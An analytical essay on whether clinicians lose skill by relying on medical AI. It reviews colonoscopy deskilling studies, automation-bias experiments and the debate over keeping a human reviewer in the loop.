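Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and its software misses something important on 100 of them. Radiologists check every scan and catch 70 of these misses. If their skill fades and they catch only 60, ten more patients a year have a missed finding. Now suppose the software issues all the reports itself, and radiologists read scans only when it is out of service for a week. Of the roughly 200 scans they read that week, ten show something important. Well-practised radiologists would miss one of these, but these radiologists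 miss five. They have lost much more skill than the radiologists in the first case, but their skill loss harms four patients rather than ten.

This does not make full automation safer. The hospital also loses the 70 catches that skilled radiologists would have made, but this loss comes from removing oversight, not from losing skill. A longer breakdown, or one that affected many hospitals at once, could also reverse the comparison. And when the system fails, people with little recent practice have to take over, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in the 1980s.

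Partial automation therefore deserves at least as much attention as full automation. The colonoscopy software the Polish specialists used only flagged possible growths, which is a low level of automation. Doctors still have to find growths themselves when it is off.

### Whether the public expects more loss from more automation

Some patients believe that unused skills fade, including the Irish participant who compared AI with the calculator and the English heart patients who worried about what would happen once staff had become used to the software. But they were talking about reliance on AI in general, and did not compare software that marks a scan with software that reports it.

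Several of the experiments on human oversight varied how much of the work the AI did. They measured people's support for AI, their willingness to see a doctor again or whom they blamed for harm. None measured how much skill people expected clinicians to lose at each level of automation, so they provide no direct evidence that the public expects more automation to cause more skill loss.

A planned Romanian experiment has a suitable design but does not include the question either. Its protocol, *From Assistance to Autonomy*, appeared in September 2026, before the researchers had collected any data. They aim to recruit 300 adults, who will imagine needing facial reconstruction after an injury and read four descriptions of how AI might help plan the operation. Depending on the description, the AI highlights anatomy on a scan, proposes three surgical plans, simulates how the patient's face would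 look after each operation, or produces a complete plan that the surgeon rarely changes.

After each description, participants will rate how acceptable, trustworthy and risky the arrangement seems and how much control the AI has, and say who would be responsible for an error. Participants might rate the risk higher because they expect surgeons to lose skill or because they expect the AI to make mistakes. The researchers could separate these worries by also asking how well surgeons would plan the operation without AI after ten years of working this way.

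Because participants will read the descriptions in different orders, their answers could show whether expected skill loss rises steadily or jumps when the AI takes over the whole plan. The answers would need careful interpretation, because both the AI's task and the surgeon's say in the plan change from one description to the next. A surgeon who looks at simulated faces still chooses the plan, so people might reasonably expect no more skill loss from the simulations than from the three proposed plans.

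## What studies of clinicians have measured

Studies of pilots and students suggest that people can lose skills that automation takes over. The most direct tests of clinicians come from colonoscopy, where doctors routinely record whether they found an adenoma. The results of these tests conflict, partly because the researchers measured different things at different times.

### What a proper test needs

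To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure how well clinicians work without AI, both before they start using it and afterwards.

A fall between the two measurements could still have another cause, such as a change in the patients or a busier clinic. A comparison group of clinicians who did not use AI over the same months helps rule this out. For example, doctors who have been using AI might go from finding adenomas in 30% of patients to 24% when they work without it, while doctors who never had AI go from 30% to 27% over the same period. Something that affected both groups probably explains three of the six percentage points, and AI the other three. The comparison is fairer if researchers assign AI at random, since doctors who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

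What the second measurement shows also depends on when it is taken. If clinicians still use AI on other days, a lower score on a test without it could reflect a change of habit as well as a loss of ability. A test several months after they stop using AI is better evidence of lasting loss, but by then they may have recovered their skills by practising unaided.

To test for never-skilling, researchers instead compare the unaided work of trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it.

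### The Polish colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The software marks possible polyps, which are growths on the bowel lining that include adenomas. Because the centres were part of a larger AI trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies on days without AI with those from the three months before AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the software.

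The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate of 28.4%. After it was introduced, their detection rate when working without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648 patients).

The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, which would mean doctors finding adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval, the range of falls reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, or 16 to 105 patients per 1,000. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

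With AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was higher than their rate without it in the same months but lower than their rate before AI arrived, although neither difference was statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues think this could affect how people interpret earlier randomised trials, in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points on average. If the doctors in those trials had become worse at unaided colonoscopy because they were also using AI, the trials would have exaggerated its benefit. Something unrelated to AI may instead have lowered detection on all days in the Polish study, with the software making up for part of the fall.

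The fall also varied considerably between centres. The paper's counts give these unaided detection rates:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI arrived | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls. Their doctors may have had more skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing has changed, could also explain this. Without Centre 3, which had the largest fall, the overall rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Excluding that centre was bound to weaken the result, but it shows how much the result depends on it.

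A similar pattern appears among the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The women started with a much higher rate, so regression to the mean may partly explain this result too. Most doctors' individual rates fell and only four rose, but some doctors performed too few colonoscopies for their figures to be reliable.

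The doctors probably did not become worse at steering the camera, a task the software had not taken over. They failed to reach the far end of the colon in 4 of 795 examinations before AI was introduced and 8 of 648 afterwards, too few failures to explain the fall in detection.

### Whether AI caused the fall

The study had no comparison group of doctors who did not use AI, so critics have suggested several other explanations.

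One possible explanation for the drop is that the patients were different. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. But the share of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether patients had alarming symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI. This is fairly good evidence against the explanation, but the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from everyone else, so it treated a 61-year-old and an 80-year-old alike. The researchers also did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

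Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested workload as another possible explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, and doctors may have done these in place of other work, so it would take a record of their whole workload to show whether they were working harder. The suspension could also have changed which patients they saw, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that it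 may have affected the results.

The seasons also differed, with the first period mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations.

The fall in detection is harder to explain without data on withdrawal time, which is how long endoscopists take to inspect the bowel as they slowly withdraw the camera. This time gives some indication of how carefully they look. If they had started withdrawing faster, they might have been in a hurry or searching less thoroughly. If they took just as long but noticed less, the problem would more likely be their attention or ability to recognise growths. Budzyń and colleagues list the missing times as a limitation and have no way to make up for them.

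In a commentary published with the study, Omer Ahmad called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). The commentary and later letters also raised doubts. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, one was that some secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, although the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half. The study therefore doesn't show whether doctors missed mainly small adenomas, which are less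 dangerous, or missed advanced ones too.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites a trial by Ladabaum and colleagues in which similar software did not improve detection. Doctors could still become less careful because they trust the software, though it is less obvious why they would come to depend on a tool that does not help them.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have just changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They assume that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, and they told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved around less when AI was on. Doctors who have learned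 to wait for the software's marks may still be able to search properly, in which case the Budzyń study detected a change of habit more than a loss of skill.

In a letter published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call this "skill reallocation". They think doctors who can count on AI to spot polyps may watch each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and judging what they find. That could be a sensible division of labour while the software is on, but exposing more of the lining does little good when it is off if the doctor isn't watching closely enough to notice a polyp.

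In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised concerns about sessile serrated lesions, which the study's detection rate did not include. These flat growths are easy to overlook and can also become cancer. Replying to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect could be larger for these lesions but said this needed testing. They also described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to determine "whether this effect is genuine". Their caution seems about right, because the study is good evidence that unaided detection fell at these centres but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

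### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a trial that tested endoscopists after they had stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more than 1,000.

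The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and calculated the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's national endoscopy register uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

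Inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients while they had AI. After they stopped using it, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate at the start. The inexperienced doctors' raw rate was higher at the end, mostly because those who found more polyps performed a larger share of the final colonoscopies. The rise almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. The patients were also older by then and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which would tend to raise the rate and could have hidden a small loss of skill. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two did about the same.

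The trial weakens the case that AI causes lasting deskilling. It was larger than the Polish study, and the researchers planned it in advance. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. A lasting fall as large as the six-point drop in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely, at least on this measure, but a smaller one is possible.

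The trial is much weaker evidence against the Polish study's finding. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, when researchers assessed the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI might make doctors less attentive during the months they use it, and the effect might wear off after they stop. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the final phase, so their overall results could hide poor performance in the first few weeks. Those weeks matter most if a hospital's AI software suddenly fails.

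The Norwegian trial may also have found no loss of skill because some of its doctors made little use of the AI. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who pay little attention to the software keep practising the search themselves, so there is less reason to expect their skills to decline. The result would then be reassuring about those doctors but not about others who rely on AI more.

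The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their colonoscopies in the final phase took place on average about 17 months after those in the first. They might have been expected to improve over that time, and a loss of skill could have cancelled out the improvement. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, which would have shown whether this happened. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

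Finally, the trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. The two results would be compatible if the Polish doctors had begun to miss mainly very small adenomas. It is uncertain how much missing these would harm patients. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent and notes that many of the extra adenomas doctors find with AI are tiny. It also reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

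### Three years at a Japanese centre

A Japanese study contradicts the Polish result more directly, because its doctors kept using AI throughout. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, and the doctors performed colonoscopies both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from the rooms without it.

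Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced improved over the three years, even in colonoscopies done without it. Among doctors who started below 25%, the unaided detection rate did not change. Okumura and colleagues think the doctors with higher starting rates may have learned from the software and applied what they learned when it was off.

They may also have improved because they had three more years of practice, as Pedersen and colleagues argue. The study had no comparison group of doctors without exposure to AI to show how much practice alone would help. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the result as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also mistakenly says that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly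 experienced.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI but only 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, doctors are making errors while using AI but have not necessarily lost any skill.

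Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 cancers, and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the researchers had not measured. The cancers were about 2 centimetres across on average, so it is hard to believe that AI made doctors overlook so many of them. But unmeasured differences are also a problem for the study's main result, because if the patients examined without AI changed over the three years, doctors' detection rates could have held up for reasons unrelated to skill.

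### Doctors who trained with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) tested for never-skilling by comparing six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with AI and three without. All six had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without AI after finishing training.

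The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also seemed to spend longer inspecting the bowel, with a median of nine minutes instead of eight, although inspection times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught these doctors to look carefully. The Polish specialists may have developed the opposite habit. Both explanations are plausible, since trainees might learn from alerts what to look for, while experienced doctors who already know might learn to wait for them.

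The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so the result is much less certain than the published confidence intervals imply. Some people are better at finding adenomas than others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five points could easily arise if the three more talented doctors happened to train with AI. The researchers used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to the two kinds of training. The study is still evidence against the idea that learning with AI inevitably prevents trainees from acquiring a skill. But these trainees performed 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the result may not apply to trainees who get less practice or whose software does more of the work.

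There is more research on AI as a teaching aid, but it addresses a different question, because a tutor that sets practice cases does not take over a student's work with patients. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines randomised trials, including 26 studies of clinical skills with 1,711 participants. The largest comparison covered nine studies of learning aids based on language models, and students who used them scored about half a standard deviation higher on average. But the confidence interval ran from no benefit to a very large one, and the review rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

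### Tests with the AI still on

In other areas of medicine, many studies that seem relevant to deskilling measure how clinicians perform while AI is available to them. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiology residents to score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19. The residents had no AI for 50 of the images, could request it for another 50, and saw its scores automatically for the rest. They made smaller errors and agreed with each other more when they had AI. The researchers used "deskilling" to mean following the AI when it was badly wrong, which the residents generally avoided. They did not test whether the residents later became worse at scoring X-rays without it.

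Trials of chatbots in diagnosis have the same limitation. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use ChatGPT identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who used only traditional resources. The trial did not include a later test without the chatbot, so it did not measure how much rheumatology, if any, the students learned from using it.

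Practising physicians gained less in two trials described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In one, 50 physicians had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74% without it. In the other, access to GPT-4 improved 92 physicians' decisions about managing patients by 6.5 percentage points. Newer models might well help more, but these trials don't show how months of using such models affects physicians' own reasoning.

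Reviews have found little direct evidence from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on how AI affects later unaided performance, even though the Norwegian and Japanese studies address the same question. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. It bases its concern on research in other kinds of imaging and on general theories of how people work with machines.

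Experiments outside medicine have more often tested people after taking AI away. *Brainrot* (2026) and *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) report that Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 novice programmers and found that AI assistance hindered skill development. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which students with unrestricted AI did better while they had it, but did worse without it than students who had never had access. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, but how much they still reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked.

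### Which kinds of loss researchers have tested

The table groups the clinical studies by the kind of loss they tested. "Not measured" means that none of these studies tested for it.

| Kind of loss | Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling while AI is still in regular use | Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors before and after AI arrived; no comparison group | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
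| Deskilling while AI is still in regular use | Okumura and colleagues | Three years at one centre with AI in half the rooms; no doctors without exposure to AI | No decline in unaided detection |
| Deskilling that lasts after AI is removed | Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors before, during and after AI use; no comparison group | No significant change in unaided detection of polyps of at least 5 mm |
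| Never-skilling | Orzeszko and colleagues | Three doctors trained with AI and three without, all assessed unaided; not randomised | Doctors trained with AI found more adenomas |
| Loss of manual skill | Budzyń and colleagues | Share of colonoscopies that did not reach the far end of the colon, a minor result of the study | 0.5% before AI and 1.2% after; too few cases to judge |
| Mis-skilling that lasts | None | – | Not measured |
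| Loss of diagnostic reasoning | None; the chatbot trials tested people with AI available | – | Not measured |
| Loss of communication skills | None | – | Not measured |
| Moral deskilling | None | – | Not measured |
| Loss of a skill by the whole profession | None | – | Not measured |

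## Why an overseer needs skill

Losing skills is more worrying, even for work that AI could do instead, because most plans for medical AI also rely on clinicians to catch its mistakes. A clinician has to notice that an output may be wrong, judge what the right answer is and act on that judgement. If software misses a tumour and reports a scan as normal, the radiologist reviewing it must find the tumour, tell it apart from a harmless blood vessel and have the authority to change the report. Skill loss threatens the ability to notice and judge errors. The ability to act depends more on the employer, although a doctor who doubts their own reading may not use the authority they have.

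Errors are especially hard to notice when the AI has left something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test. A doctor can check and approve every recommendation on a list without realising that one is missing. To notice the omission, the doctor has to work out at least the outline of a plan independently, which takes effort the AI was supposed to save.

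Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to software may lose the visual skill they need to question its results. Hospitals want such software largely because they are short of pathologists, so they can spare little of their pathologists' time for maintaining that skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

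Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants where operators monitor automatic controls. Designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators must then do the tasks that designers could not automate, monitor the system, and take over when it fails, so they handle the hardest cases with the least practice.

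Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automated systems well. Nobody can concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, so operators may overlook a rare fault. They usually take over when something has gone wrong, and then they need more skill than usual after a long time without practice. Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, which later generations would not have done. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely intervene.

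Another of the ironies has since come up in the argument about medicine. If a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, it is odd to ask a person to check that they are right. The person can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

Doctors who review AI output most resemble Bainbridge's operators when software handles routine patients alone and passes on only the ones it cannot classify. Radiologists who read every scan alongside the software are less like those operators, because they still see ordinary cases all day.

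### When review helps and when it does harm

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A clinician who reviews them all and corrects 60% of the errors leaves 20. A clinician who has lost some skill and corrects only 40% leaves 30, so ten more patients get a wrong result.

Clinicians also overturn correct answers. If they overturn 4% of the 950 correct readings, they introduce 38 new errors. Even the more skilled clinician, who corrected 30 errors, then does harm overall, because total errors rise from 50 to 58. With the less skilled clinician, they rise to 68.

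In general, let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the clinician wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

*e* · *d* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

The left side is the share of all cases in which the clinician corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the clinician overturns a correct answer. Equivalently, *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, clinicians must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, they must be more than 999 times as likely. The table shows what share of correct answers clinicians would have to overturn to cancel out the benefit of review.

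| AI error rate | Clinician corrects 60% of errors | Clinician corrects 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.61% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

As an AI improves, its overseer has to be better at telling its errors from its correct answers, but also gets less practice at catching errors. If clinicians overruled the AI only when they were certain, they could overturn fewer correct answers, but they would let through errors they merely suspected. They need skill to catch most errors while overturning few correct answers.

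The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If the 30 errors the clinician corrects are all missed cancers and the 38 errors the clinician introduces are all false alarms, review is worthwhile. It may not be worthwhile if some of the introduced errors are cancers that the software found and the clinician dismissed.

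The formula also compares review with AI working alone, but most hospitals do not use AI that way. An imperfect reviewer working with AI may be a large improvement over a doctor without AI.

### How clinicians respond when the AI is wrong

Some experiments provide enough detail to estimate these rates. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answers and citations from CORA, an AI system that searches medical sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

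By the paper's counts, CORA alone would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians did better with CORA than without it but worse than CORA alone. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong (34%) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10%). If they had still corrected 34% of CORA's errors, their review would have reduced the total number of errors only if they had gone wrong in less than about 5% of the decisions CORA got right.

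Citations made CORA's mistakes more persuasive. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of its citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Explanations can have a similar effect. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged an AI's findings on chest X-rays, and written explanations made them rely on it too much. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the AI reduced this overreliance.

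Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These were the shares of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
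|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI was right. A hospital whose software was usually right could therefore struggle to tell from everyday results which radiologists could catch an error. Even the very experienced radiologists followed the AI into many mistakes. However, the AI was wrong unusually often, and the figures do not show how these radiologists would have read the same mammograms unaided.

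*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern when doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections. On an index where values above 1 mean that the AI tended to mislead people, medical students scored 1.4 and clinicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. The experienced clinicians were also less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI had the right one. Experience seems to help with both rates in the formula.

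One proposed safeguard is for the AI to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, known as selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 American clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease), and a patient may have several at once. Each clinician chose treatments for nine written cases based on real hospital patients, the first three without AI and the other six with it. For the six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all the AI's predictions or to see a message that it deferred to them when its prediction was likely to mislead. These results cover only the conditions the AI would have withheld, about 89% of which it had got wrong:

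| | Without AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred to the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's prediction and leaving the decision to clinicians prevented an increase in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. A system in real use would probably do worse, because it could not use known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, as the researchers did. Clinicians also got many of these cases wrong without AI. When a system leaves the most difficult decisions to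 people, as Bainbridge described, those decisions can be only as good as people's unaided judgement.

Seeing a wrong prediction reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians, who train for longer. The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory, but it fits the results on experience.

Automation bias varies widely between tasks. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The same paper cites a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The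 researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did worse by adopting the AI's error.

Some evidence from real care is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. Doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot were almost indistinguishable from their notes on other patients, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments. The trial did not measure whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

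These studies all compare clinicians who differ in experience or training, or the same clinicians under different conditions. None measured whether clinicians became worse at catching errors as they lost skill. It is reasonable to expect this, but very experienced radiologists may have resisted bad suggestions partly because they were more confident.

### The case against a human in the loop

If AI is better than doctors, asking doctors to check it may do harm. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, made this argument in *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, predicts that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some clinical tasks by 2030, and perhaps for many.

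They argue that AI already equals or outperforms doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. In 377 complex cases, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so 15.9% of the time on 302 of the same cases. Across 159 simulated consultations, physicians who assessed Google's AMIE system thought it took a better medical history than doctors did. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

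The article cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people and AI improved results when people were better at the task, but when AI was better, adding a person made results worse than AI alone. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker because it doesn't show that the teams did worse than AI.

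Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons why doctors might make AI perform worse. People often distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and experts distrust it most. Doctors who have come to rely on AI may also become less able to judge its answers. The article therefore uses deskilling as a reason to take doctors out of the loop, while others use it as a reason to keep doctors' skills up.

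Emanuel gives an explanation that closely matches the formula in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He says that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. At that accuracy, even a doctor who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they overturned more than about one in 1,000 correct answers.

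In a further argument, published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI system questioned patients online and suggested treatments. Physicians then saw the patients, with access to the AI's suggestions, and made worse recommendations than the AI had. This is stronger evidence than a test on written cases, although the physicians may not have read all the suggestions. They were also deciding on treatment themselves, and a reviewer who intervened only after spotting a clear error might have overturned fewer good suggestions.

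Wu and colleagues' randomised study also supports part of the case. They asked 101 American physicians to write plans for patients in three ways: without AI, with access to GPT-5.4 and with any resources they liked. AI improved the plans, but physicians who had it still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and some hardly used it.

Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. They have a financial interest in the conclusion, but the independent results just described are consistent with it. Emanuel and coauthors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Many of those simulations also put doctors at a disadvantage. In a test of a Microsoft system on 56 difficult cases, for example, the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

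### What a human reviewer could still add

Better answers on a test do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason to test whether autonomous AI improves patients' health before adopting it. The trial does not show that adding a doctor would help, and human review should have to pass the same test.

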